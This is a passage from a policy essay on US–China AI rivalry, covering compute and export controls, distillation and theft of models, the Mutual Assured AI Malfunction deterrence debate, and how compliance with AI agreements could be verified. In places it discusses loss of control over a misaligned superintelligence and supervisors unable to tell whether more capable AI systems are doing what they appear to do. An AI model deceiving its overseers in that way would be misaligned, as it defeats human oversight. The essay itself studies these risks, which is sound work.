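The American advantage in compute is much larger. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and that OpenAI's advantage was larger still. The gap between the two countries may be smaller, because the comparison leaves out Alibaba and ByteDance, which are far richer than MiniMax or Zhipu.

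A country can be far ahead in compute without being equally far ahead in models. Epoch estimates that xAI, Elon Musk's company, used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 in 2025, and that Alibaba used 1.5 × 10²⁵ to train Qwen3-Max, about 33 times fewer. Yet Grok 4 scored only two points higher on Epoch's index, a gap equal to less than two months of progress at the frontier. Epoch calls both estimates speculative, and xAI may have used its chips inefficiently. But the example suggests that Chinese companies have found ways to build models nearly as good with less compute, whether by working more efficiently or by copying.

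Since October 2022, the United States has tried to limit the compute available to China. That month the Commerce Department stopped Nvidia from selling China its best AI chips, and restricted sales of the machines that make advanced chips. Nvidia designed slower versions that the rules allowed, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. The Commerce Department banned those versions in October 2023, so Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20. The Trump administration blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July.

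In December 2025 President Trump went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip one generation behind its newest, in return for 25% of the revenue. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

In November 2026 the government tightened the rules on a different route to chips. A Chinese company that could not buy a leading Nvidia chip could still rent time on one in a data center in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a new rule that subjects sales to such data centers to much more scrutiny. Exporters will also need licenses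 to ship chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026).

The new rule does not show that Washington has settled on a policy. It came out days before a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, and during a scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company. American investigators had been looking into Megaspeed since 2024 as part of an inquiry into whether foreign firms were diverting Nvidia chips to China. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) also describes a dispute in the White House Situation Room between the treasury and commerce secretaries. The administration has both loosened and tightened the controls within a year and could do either again, especially if it came to see chips as something to bargain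 with.

Aschenbrenner did not expect export controls to stop China. He noted in *Situational Awareness* that Chinese factories could already make 7-nanometer chips, the same generation as the Nvidia A100s that companies were using in 2020, and said this was good enough. He thought Huawei's version gave a third to a half as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's, a gap that a determined government could make up by spending more. He called the number of chips China could make a critical open question.

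So far he seems right about the quality of the chips, but he seems to have overestimated how many China could make. Huawei has trained large models on its own chips. But Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, and Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that it planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026. Nvidia sells millions of AI chips a year, and its newest ones are considerably more powerful. China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so its factories have to put each 7-nanometer wafer through extra steps, which slows production and ruins more chips. Fast memory is also scarce. Both figures for Huawei are uncertain, because Kessler had a reason to make the controls sound effective and Huawei may not meet its target. But even tripling production in a year would leave Huawei far behind Nvidia.

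This makes the H200 decision more important. American sales would have little effect beyond Nvidia's profits if China could make enough chips of its own, but it can't, so each H200 adds to the resource that Chinese developers lack most.

### What China can steal or copy

Aschenbrenner feared above all that China would steal the weights of a leading model. The publicly known thefts and break-ins are less dramatic. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers in 2022 and 2023, while he worked with Chinese firms. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and read employees' discussions of their technology. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker had no link to a foreign government.

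Neither case involved weights, but that is only mildly reassuring, since a spy agency that had stolen a model would not announce it and the victim might not know. RAND concluded in 2024 that AI companies would need government help to withstand a determined attack by the most capable states. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025, it said they were not meant to stop state programs that specifically targeted the company. Both statements are old, and companies reveal few details of their defenses, so outsiders can't tell how much security has improved.

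There is much better evidence of copying through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights, only access to the model, which it can often buy. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges to copy its Claude models. The House committees found that much of China's "apparent progress" relied on capabilities taken from American models, and that some American firms were helping to supply the training data.

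Others think copying explains much less. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that it contributed at most a little to Kimi K3, and that the model resulted from good work on data, algorithms and scale. The head of Arena, which ran the front-end coding tests, told The Information that the model challenged the idea that China was advancing simply by learning from American models. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distillation, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* says the model's poor results on cyberattacks are what one would expect of a copy. A developer short of compute might also do badly at difficult tasks without having copied anything, though, so the cyber results can't settle whether Moonshot did.

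The size of the American lead affects how much of it the United States could safely give up. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) suggest asking instead how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate what China can do with its own compute, talent and data from what it gets from America through smuggled chips, copied models and spying.

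Suppose the lead is eight months and American companies pause for six. If Chinese developers keep up their usual pace unaided, the lead falls to two months. If they manage only half that pace without new American models to learn from, it falls to five. The five-month figure may be too high, because they could keep copying American models already on the market during the pause. If the lead is four months, a six-month pause would leave the United States two months behind if Chinese developers kept their usual pace, and one month ahead if they slowed to half of it.

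Both leads are much shorter than Aschenbrenner wanted. The longer one might allow the six-month pause, but that would leave the United States almost no margin for error in its estimates, which differ by several months. An American government that believed the headlines about Kimi K3 might not dare to pause at all.

### Whether automated research would widen the gap

The best reason to expect a longer lead is that automated AI research needs compute both to run the AI researchers and to carry out their experiments. A country with ten times the chips could do far more of both. Companies could also keep their best models for internal research, which would leave China unable to distill them. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation could lead to a nine-month gap.

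The lead could also come to matter more without getting longer. If automated research moved ten times as fast, as Aschenbrenner predicted, an eight-month head start in automating it would equal more than six and a half years of ordinary progress. A gap that is an inconvenience to the country behind today could then be decisive.

But China may start automating AI research less than eight months after the United States. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, saw early signs of automated AI research at Moonshot in July. Chinese developers might need only a model good enough to speed up their own work, not the best in the world. Sales of H200s would give them more chips to run it on. If tenfold progress depended on a few new methods, an employee who passed them on could help China make up much of the time it had lost.

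The theft of model weights that Aschenbrenner feared would shrink the American lead more than any of these developments. China would then trail only in how many copies and experiments it could run. Most of the remaining lead would be the American advantage in compute, which export policy can widen or narrow.

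## Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

A lead of four to eight months gives the United States little time to work on safety. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who was then head of Scale AI, a training data company. They argue that the United States might not get to use even those months, because a rival would try to sabotage any project that looked close to superintelligence. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD).

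Aschenbrenner had noticed the same temptation to disable a rival's clusters, but he treated it as a danger to overcome in order to win. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to base a strategy on it. They argue that if each government expects the other to sabotage a bid for dominance, neither has much reason to attempt it, and the two can restrain each other without a signed agreement.

### Why a rival would feel threatened either way

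Chinese leaders would have a reason to stop an American superintelligence project whether or not they thought American alignment research was any good. If the project succeeded and kept the superintelligence under control, the United States could develop weapons that no other country could match, perhaps including defenses that make Chinese nuclear missiles useless. If the project lost control, a misaligned superintelligence would endanger China as much as the United States. A breakthrough in alignment would remove only the second danger, and might make the first one worse, because a superintelligence is more useful as a weapon if it obeys its owner.

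Promises would do little to reassure rivals. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that Russia, for example, would take no comfort from an assurance that the United States would use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. They think even a country only a few months behind should worry, because they expect the decisive step to be an "intelligence recursion", their term for AI research that AI systems do entirely by themselves. This could turn a small lead into an enormous one.

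### The ladder, and how to steady it

A government would begin with the mildest response, espionage, to find out whether a rival has an AI project that needs to be stopped. It could then turn to covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run, and after that to open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply. Missile strikes on data centers are a last resort, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a state would probably not need. A state could escalate further by threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI, which would turn the dispute into a general military crisis.

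Escalating in steps gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether something mild will work. David Abecassis makes this point in *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that later drafted a treaty. One doubt about Katzke and Futerman's argument is that it is hard to imagine China bombing a nuclear-armed country over computer research. The lower steps weaken this doubt because they include hacking, which is quite easy to imagine China doing.

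*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that threats of sabotage may be the default if countries do nothing else. As precedents, it lists the Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear research, the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage in North Korea. These cases show that states are willing to sabotage each other's weapons programs, but Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and North Korea built its bombs anyway.

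Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states could sabotage frontier AI development today. Such development needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centers so large and hot that a company could not easily put them underground. Most labs have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money that it would rather spend on better models.

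Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't expect the standoff to stay stable without help, so they recommend several ways of steadying it:

- Governments should declare which kinds of AI project they would treat as a threat, and what they would do about one.
- They should keep talking, so that the red lines can change with the technology and neither side mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war.
- Companies should build large data centers far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. This borrows from the Cold War idea of sparing cities in a nuclear exchange.
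- Each side should let the other see enough to tell a dangerous project from a chatbot service, since both run on the same kind of chips in the same kind of building.

Countries normally protect their most valuable research as well as they can, but MAIM's proponents want both sides to avoid hardening data centers so much that a rival sees it as a drastic escalation. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, a frightened rival would have only missiles left. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls deterrence by missiles "a dangerously unstable situation" and predicts that better defenses will push the two countries toward it. MAIM therefore works best while AI companies are fairly bad at protecting themselves.

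### The objection to a Manhattan Project, and the rest of the strategy

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang object that a Manhattan Project for AGI, like the one Congress's commission on China had recommended, assumes rivals would accept permanent inferiority, or the risk of everyone's death, without trying to prevent either. A government project on that scale would be hard to hide, so the merged and guarded program that Aschenbrenner hoped would protect the American lead might instead show China what to attack.

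The objection also applies to private companies, because one that automated its AI research would alarm Beijing as much as a government lab would. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most frontier companies plan to do this. To keep its side of the bargain, Washington would have to restrain American companies as well as forgo its own project.

Deterrence is one of the strategy's three parts. The second, nonproliferation, is aimed at terrorists and other groups that have no AI projects to sabotage. Governments would track AI chips about as carefully as they track the material for nuclear bombs, companies would guard their model weights, and developers would build in safeguards against uses such as designing a virus. This differs from Aschenbrenner's nonproliferation regime, which was a bargain for the losers of the race. In this strategy, the United States and China are both still racing, and both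 have reason to keep dangerous AI away from everyone else.

The third part of the strategy is competitiveness. A country that gives up on a monopoly still wants to be rich and well armed, so the authors recommend making more chips at home, in case China attacks Taiwan, and using AI throughout the economy and the armed forces. This makes the strategy more likely to win support in Washington than a moratorium. It also means both sides keep accumulating chips and capable models, which would help anyone who later decided to break out.

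Deterrence and nonproliferation call for different levels of security at AI labs. A lab that can keep out Chinese intelligence can certainly keep out terrorists, but it also stops Beijing from seeing American progress, and seeing that progress is supposed to keep Beijing calm. Delaney (2025), in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, concludes that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should not want labs to reach the highest level of security. One defender of the MAIM paper has suggested, in a comment on an earlier article Delaney co-wrote, that stealing a model's weights is a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries, whereas Aschenbrenner considered such theft the worst thing that could happen.

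### A description or a policy?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny recommending attacks on other countries' AI facilities. They compare themselves to the strategists who analyzed mutual assured destruction without advocating nuclear war. They think governments already have the means and incentive to threaten each other's destabilizing AI projects, and that a standoff similar to nuclear deterrence may soon follow.

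But they plainly recommend a policy, since they tell governments how to keep the standoff stable. The center's advocacy arm, the CAIS Action Fund, has said that policymakers "must put this strategy into action". Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complained that the paper blurred its description with its policy. The defender who commented on their article conceded that the paper could have been clearer. In the defender's account, it describes a situation in which large AI projects are vulnerable and rivals have reason to exploit this, and it recommends that states preserve that situation even if new technology or better defenses would let them escape it.

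The two claims need different evidence. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has tried to estimate the probability that the description is correct. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China will expect a unilateral American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. If China does expect this, he sees a 60% chance that it would respond with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. Even if China were certain to expect that loss of power, the result would be only 36%.

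These are one analyst's guesses, but the analyst takes the argument seriously, and the guesses are far from what "assured" suggests.

### What a threat does to the incentive to cheat

In this reference's compliance condition, the threat of sabotage raises L, the loss a cheater suffers if caught in time. If a breakout is worth 100 and mutual restraint is worth 20, raising L from 20 to 100 lowers the chance of detection needed from 0.67 to 0.4. Deterrence could then work even if spies missed more than half of all secret projects.

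This works only if the state that might cheat believes the threat. If it sees an even chance that its rival would back down and inflict only the earlier loss of 20, L averages 60 and the required probability of detection rises to 0.5. If it doesn't believe the threat at all, the required probability is the same as it was without the threat. Better intelligence and more frightening threats can substitute for each other only up to a point, because a government will hesitate to carry out a frightening threat on poor evidence.

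### Watching a rival's progress

Jason Ross Arnold discusses the intelligence problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits. Arnold accepts that spies can count chips and data centers, but doubts that these counts show how close a country is to superintelligence. A new algorithm might matter more and could not be photographed. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them, even though anyone could use the company's products.

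He adds that progress might come faster than an intelligence service can report it, and might be spread over a dozen labs. Espionage is itself provocative, because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal it too. Arnold thinks spying is easier for China, since American labs are lax about security and an open society is easier to infiltrate.

The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and attack a project that does not exist, or it might miss a breakthrough and never get the chance to attack. False alarms could easily be more common than missed breakthroughs. Suppose a rival is secretly automating its research in one year out of ten, and spies would notice 80% of the time but raise a false alarm in 20% of the other years. About seven in ten alarms would then be false.

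Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence would cause trouble in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, because frightened states would attack on bad information. They add that the inspections and regular talks they propose would improve the information. This answers Arnold in part, but a government that has declared that it will sabotage a certain kind of project will find it harder to wait for better evidence.

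MIRI points out that the argument is also circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections. But without inspections, they can't see whether the other side has crossed the line, so they can't sensibly threaten to punish it. Abecassis thinks the only way out would be to threaten things with no clear connection to dangerous AI, which is close to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja expect inspections to come gradually. Deterrence would start with whatever each side's spies can find out, and the fear of mistakes would give both governments a reason to allow inspections. This is plausible over a calm decade, but much less so if the decisive research takes a few months.

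### A red line that nobody can see

Under MAIM, the clearest red line is fully automated AI research, with thousands of AI systems building their successors. Hendrycks has said this would probably take months to produce superintelligence, and that rivals could detect and disrupt it in that time.

Abecassis thinks this is about as late as anyone could draw the line, and doubts that a country would ever cross it at a definite moment. Better models speed up human researchers a little at a time, so a developer can approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. A company can also get closer to automated research without aiming at it, because a model that is better at general programming is better at AI research too. Developers have trouble predicting what their models will be able to do, and can add abilities after training has finished. A foreign spy would have to judge all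 this from outside. The problem may already have begun. Clark saw early signs of automated research at Moonshot in July 2026, and nobody treated them as a reason to attack Beijing.

In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive, and nobody has tried to find out. Laws use vague words such as "reasonable" and still constrain people. If all other communication fails, a state can use a small act of sabotage to signal that the other side has gone too far.

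Vagueness about the response is less of a problem than vagueness about the offense. When the power grid goes down, everyone knows that something has happened, even if they disagree about how to respond, but a shift from 80% to 95% automated research would be invisible from outside. Delaney defends ambiguity with the example that Russia doesn't know exactly what would make NATO shoot down one of its aircraft, but in that case NATO can at least see the aircraft.

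MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the gathering of large numbers of them in data centers. Other countries could see those activities and would have years to respond. But such a line would rule out many useful AI systems along with the dangerous ones. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if automated research turns out to be too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, the same inspections could support earlier red lines.

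### If sabotage only delays

MIRI doubts that a rival that can see the line and is willing to act could do enough damage. A developer whose training run goes wrong can go back to the last good copy of the model. Perhaps the most famous act of cyber sabotage, the Stuxnet computer worm, probably affected only 11% of the Iranian uranium centrifuges it could have. Abecassis reports that in war games about superintelligence, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other in secret. This slowed both projects, but he had not seen a game in which sabotage stopped one. War games are weak evidence, since the people who design and play them have to guess whether an attack would work.

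Delay greatly weakens the threat. Suppose that a cheater, after getting caught and sabotaged, still has a chance k of rebuilding and winning. The compliance condition becomes

d ≥ (W − R) / ((1 − k)W + L)

The table keeps W at 100 and R at 20.

| Cost of getting caught (L) | Detection needed if sabotage ends the project | Detection needed if the project has a 50% chance of recovering and winning |
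|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.67 | No level is enough |
| 60 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

In the top row, a state with a 50% chance of recovery should cheat even if it is sure to get caught. To deter it, the rival has to threaten something worse than the loss of some computers. MIRI describes this as a move from deterrence by denial, which makes an attempt fail, to deterrence by punishment, which makes the state regret the attempt. Punishment is usually more dangerous because it means attacking things the other side values for other reasons.

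Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, made a related objection in 2025, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argued that a country loses about as much by halting its own program as by having a rival wreck it, so the threat of sabotage gives it no reason to halt. Their argument leaves out that the rival would halt in return.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer both objections by lowering the standard. They say MAIM can be useful even against a state that is determined to race. That state would have to spend money on hardening its data centers, which would slow it down, and it might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know what kind of state they faced. All of this seems right, but it describes harassment more than deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja make a stronger argument when they say that few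 governments would keep racing in the face of such a response.

A delay is useful for gaining time if it slows both sides, but it could do harm if it slows only the leader. An American project with an eight-month lead that lost six months to Chinese sabotage would be only two months ahead, with no time to stop for safety.

### Whether strikes would start a war

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), Michael Mazarr repeats the RAND researchers' view that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. He thinks the threat of sabotage would also make a crisis much worse. Each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

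An attacker might have to hit hundreds of sites to cripple a country's whole AI industry. Hendrycks and Khoja consider a narrower goal, interrupting one company's automated research, which might require disabling only a few very large data centers. But companies keep building more of these centers, and one that expected an attack could spread its work among them.

Even a cyberattack might be too dangerous to attempt. Wildeford and Delaney note that an American nuclear policy review in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same warning as proof that vague threats work. If that warning has kept foreign hackers away from the power grid, it might also keep them away from American data centers, in which case China's threat to sabotage an AI project would not be credible.

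Wildeford and Delaney also describe how the United States could refuse the bargain by promising massive retaliation for any sabotage, hardening its data centers and hiding its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a standoff without agreed red lines. The defender of MAIM who commented on their article granted that the strategy was plausible, though destabilizing.

Hendrycks and Khoja blame escalation on the bid for superintelligence itself. They say a rival could consider the bid an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defense. They expect that without MAIM some countries would skip the intermediate steps of escalation, and that Russia, with a weak AI industry and a large nuclear arsenal, might prefer outright war to certain defeat. They also think opinion will change as officials come to understand the stakes, and point out that MAD would have sounded absurd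 in 1930.

Governments today regard training an AI model as ordinary business and bombing a data center as an act of war. These norms can change, but if China came to see training as aggression and bombing as self-defense before the United States did, the United States would still consider a bombing an attack.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Wildeford and Delaney list seven things that made MAD work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, visible on its way, and easy to trace. Enough weapons survive it for the victim to retaliate, and the retaliation gets through. The weapons don't launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney find that MAIM lacks several of these features and that the others are doubtful.

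Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of the list doesn't apply. MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, while under MAIM a state acts beforehand to stop a project it fears. A developer that expects sabotage to make its project fail is deterred even if it can't trace the sabotage. This answers the point about attribution and much of the point about surviving a first strike.

But the same reply concedes the point Mazarr considers most important. Under MAD, a leader who was unsure whether an attack was coming could wait, knowing that the submarines would survive, but under MAIM a state that waits may lose everything. Mazarr says that the theory "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War, and on this point he has the stronger argument. Hendrycks and Khoja partly allow for this difference, since they want MAIM to hold only for "some years", until the two countries can move to something they can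 verify, whereas MAD has had to last for generations.

*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, goes further and calls MAIM "a demonstrably false concept" because it doesn't settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by departing alone. This is too strong mathematically, since any game with a finite number of players and choices has at least one Nash equilibrium if players may choose at random. The useful question is whether mutual restraint is an equilibrium, and the compliance condition suggests that it can be if detection is good enough and the threat is believable. The article's other complaint, that uncertainty encourages miscalculation, doesn't need a proof and is harder to dismiss.

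### Resilience as the 2026 alternative

Mazarr proposes a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. Each would watch the other closely and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Above all, each would make itself harder to hurt by dispersing and defending its data centers, improving cybersecurity, and preparing the public for disruption. David Frelinger and Karl Mueller, also at RAND, make a similar proposal in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). They want a more resilient AI ecosystem to deter conflict without disrupting American progress.

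These proposals take nearly the opposite position from MAIM on hardening. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a rival will see hardened data centers as preparation for a breakout, while Mazarr believes that a country that can absorb an attack has less reason to panic. Each could be right, depending on how sudden the danger is. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so that no country is ever about to gain a decisive advantage. The 2026 test results offer some support for his view that progress will be uneven, since Kimi K3 led in front-end coding but trailed badly in cyberattacks. But they don't show that progress will remain gradual once AI does the research, and small steps at ten times the normal speed could still leave a rival years behind.

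The RAND strategies would provide less time for alignment than MAIM, because they make a race less likely to end in war but don't call for anyone to slow down.

Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that neither government seemed to be thinking in terms of MAIM. American officials assumed that they were ahead and could stay there. By most accounts, Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. This counts against the claim that MAIM describes the world as it is, because a threat can't deter anyone if neither side knows it is making it. Both governments could discover the threat quickly in a crisis, however.

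### What development short of the red line would allow

Hendrycks and Khoja define the forbidden step as "fully autonomous AI research and development", as distinct from the AI-assisted research that companies do now. Developers could therefore keep training better models, selling them and using them in the lab, as long as people remained in charge of the research. They could also study alignment on systems more capable than today's, without the pressure of a rival about to fully automate its research. Hendrycks and Khoja consider automated research dangerous in itself, because AI systems would have broad freedom to design their successors with very little human checking.

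MAIM would rule out much of Aschenbrenner's plan to have AI systems align their own successors. A Chinese intelligence officer could not tell a data center where AI systems were studying how to align their successors from one where they were building them, and the same systems could switch from one task to the other in an afternoon. Human researchers would have to do more of the alignment work, or the United States would have to let China see what the AI systems were doing.

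Whether the extra time is worth the danger depends on how hard alignment is. Delaney compares a race that America wins, a negotiated slowdown, and a nuclear war set off by sabotage. Suppose, for illustration, that a future under American leadership is worth 100 if alignment succeeds, a future shared with China is worth 80, and failed alignment and nuclear war are both worth nothing. If a slowdown raises the chance of solving alignment from 50% to 70%, it is the better choice only if the risk of war is below about 11%. If alignment is harder, and a slowdown raises the chance from 20% to 50%, it is the better choice at any risk of war below 50%. This helps explain why people who agree about the strategic facts can still disagree about MAIM.

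Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the standoff to be temporary. They hope it will give both governments a reason to accept inspections, and that inspections will make real agreements possible. Delaney likewise thinks MAIM could not hold for long without verification, because each side would be tempted to break out before the other did. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* would instead keep the threat in place permanently by putting computing resources under an international organization and giving every member country significant means of deterrence.

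In their conclusion, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine that after a period of economic growth and better relations, several countries might together supervise a slow version of the automated research that MAIM had until then prevented. The countries would accept only a low risk of losing control, and would negotiate beforehand how to share the benefits. This would remove the weak point of Aschenbrenner's offer to China, which was that it depended on trusting the promises of a single winner. The supervisors would still need a way to tell whether AI systems more capable than themselves were doing what they appeared to be doing, and they would have to agree on what evidence was alarming enough to justify stopping.

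## How compliance with an AI agreement could be checked

Aschenbrenner's case against a treaty assumes that a government could cheat for long enough to win before anyone noticed. Whether that is possible depends on what inspectors, instruments and spies can detect. Researchers have worked on this question since at least 2023, and most think that governments could start counting AI chips now but would need years of engineering before they could be sure what the chips were doing.

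In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart, both at MIRI, asked how the United States and China could each check that the other was complying with an agreement. They assumed a state would spend billions of dollars on a secret AI project and perhaps billions more on deceiving inspectors. They wanted checks that would make such a project take at least a hundred times as long, but thought weaker checks could still help in combination.

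### What there is to check

An agreement could limit where chips go, what data centers do, how much compute a training run uses, or which models a company may deploy. A training run is the long computation that produces a model. Inference is running the finished model, for customers or the company's own staff.

In a RAND working paper that draws on 18 interviews with experts, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reduce the problem to four questions. Each government would first declare its large computing clusters and what it used them for. Inspectors would then ask:

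- Did the declared work happen as described?
- Did that work obey the rules?
- Did the declared data centers do anything else?
- Are there any clusters that nobody declared?

If inspectors could answer all four questions satisfactorily, they could rule out a large violation, which Baker and colleagues define as one that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. But a cheater has to evade only one of the checks and will choose the weakest. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of attempts to misuse a declared data center but only 40% of attempts to build a secret one. A cheater would then build a secret one, so d in this reference's compliance condition would be about 0.4, however good the first check is.

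Inspections are also useful only if the rule being checked reduces the danger from AI. Scher and Thiergart used a cap on training compute as their example because nobody knows how to sort future AI projects into safe and dangerous ones, and the amount of compute is a rough proxy for danger. A government could also prove that its model passed an agreed safety test, but the science of such tests is at an early stage, and a dangerous model might pass.

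### Counting chips

The simplest check is a register of AI chips, with inspectors who visit data centers to count the chips and cameras to record anyone moving them. Scher and Thiergart thought governments could set this up in less than a year if they let the inspectors in.

Inspectors would not have to look at every chip. If a fraction f of the registered chips has gone missing, the chance that a random sample of n chips includes at least one of the missing ones is

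1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a state diverted 10,000 (1%) of the million chips listed on a register, inspectors who asked to see 300 of the listed chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

Chips that were never on the register would be hard to track. New ones are fairly easy to record, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, and they need lithography machines that only one company, ASML, can supply. But companies had already bought millions of AI chips by 2024 without any central record of who owned them. Governments would have to trace these from sales documents, voluntary reports and intelligence, and would never be sure they had found them all. Scher and Thiergart still preferred tracing chips to searching for secret data centers, which can look like any of the tens of thousands of ordinary ones.

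The United States has a reason to build part of such a system even without a treaty, because it wants to know where its exported chips end up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks that could be in place in about a year. They would establish whether chips are still where the exporter said they would be, whether the buyer is genuine, and whether anyone is using the chips for a prohibited purpose. According to the paper, the same checks could help monitor an international agreement. They would cover only part of the problem with China, because American exporters can impose conditions on the chips they sell but not on those that Huawei makes and installs in China.

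AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who would work alongside staff at labs and data centers, as they do at nuclear plants and banks. The article compares hiding an unapproved training run from these inspectors to taking off from a runway without air-traffic control noticing. That seems reasonable for sites where inspectors are present, but a cheater would prefer to train at a site they don't know about.

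### Six ways of finding out what chips are doing

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent "layers" of verification. A government could in principle answer all four questions with any one of them, so using several would give it backups.

| Layer | What it observes | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The code, data and models that the chip runs | Nearly everything, if someone breaks the chip's security | Early versions exist but are probably hackable |
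| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Models and data in transit | Partly designed; the analysis is unsolved |
| Analog sensors | Power use, heat and electromagnetic signals | Little from the sensors, but inspectors must also re-run samples of the work | Simple sensors exist; the method is unfinished |
| Whistleblower programs | What employees know and choose to report | Trade secrets unrelated to any violation | Could start soon |
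| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between what people say and what their employer declared | Trade secrets unrelated to any violation | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies, intercepts and hacking can obtain | Anything, including model weights | In use already |

#### Chips that report on themselves

A chip with secure boot runs only approved system software, which could keep a signed record of every job. This would give inspectors a more complete view than any other layer of verification. Servers around the world could also check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply would show that the chip was nearby.

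Both methods depend on a secret key inside the chip. Anyone who extracted the key could make a different chip pass for the original, and the record suggests that a capable state could extract one. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. By Intel's count, researchers discovered 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. The company that designed the chip might also be helping its government cheat.

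Scher and Thiergart thought that sufficiently secure chips were at least two years away, and that they would take more than a year after that to make up most of the chips in use. Replacing old chips would also be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that four million of Nvidia's H100 chips, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion.

#### Devices attached to the chips

Inspectors could attach separate devices that both governments had examined, without altering the chips themselves. The most ambitious version puts a small secure processor next to each AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a version reporting a chip's location would take one to two years to develop, and about another year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips.

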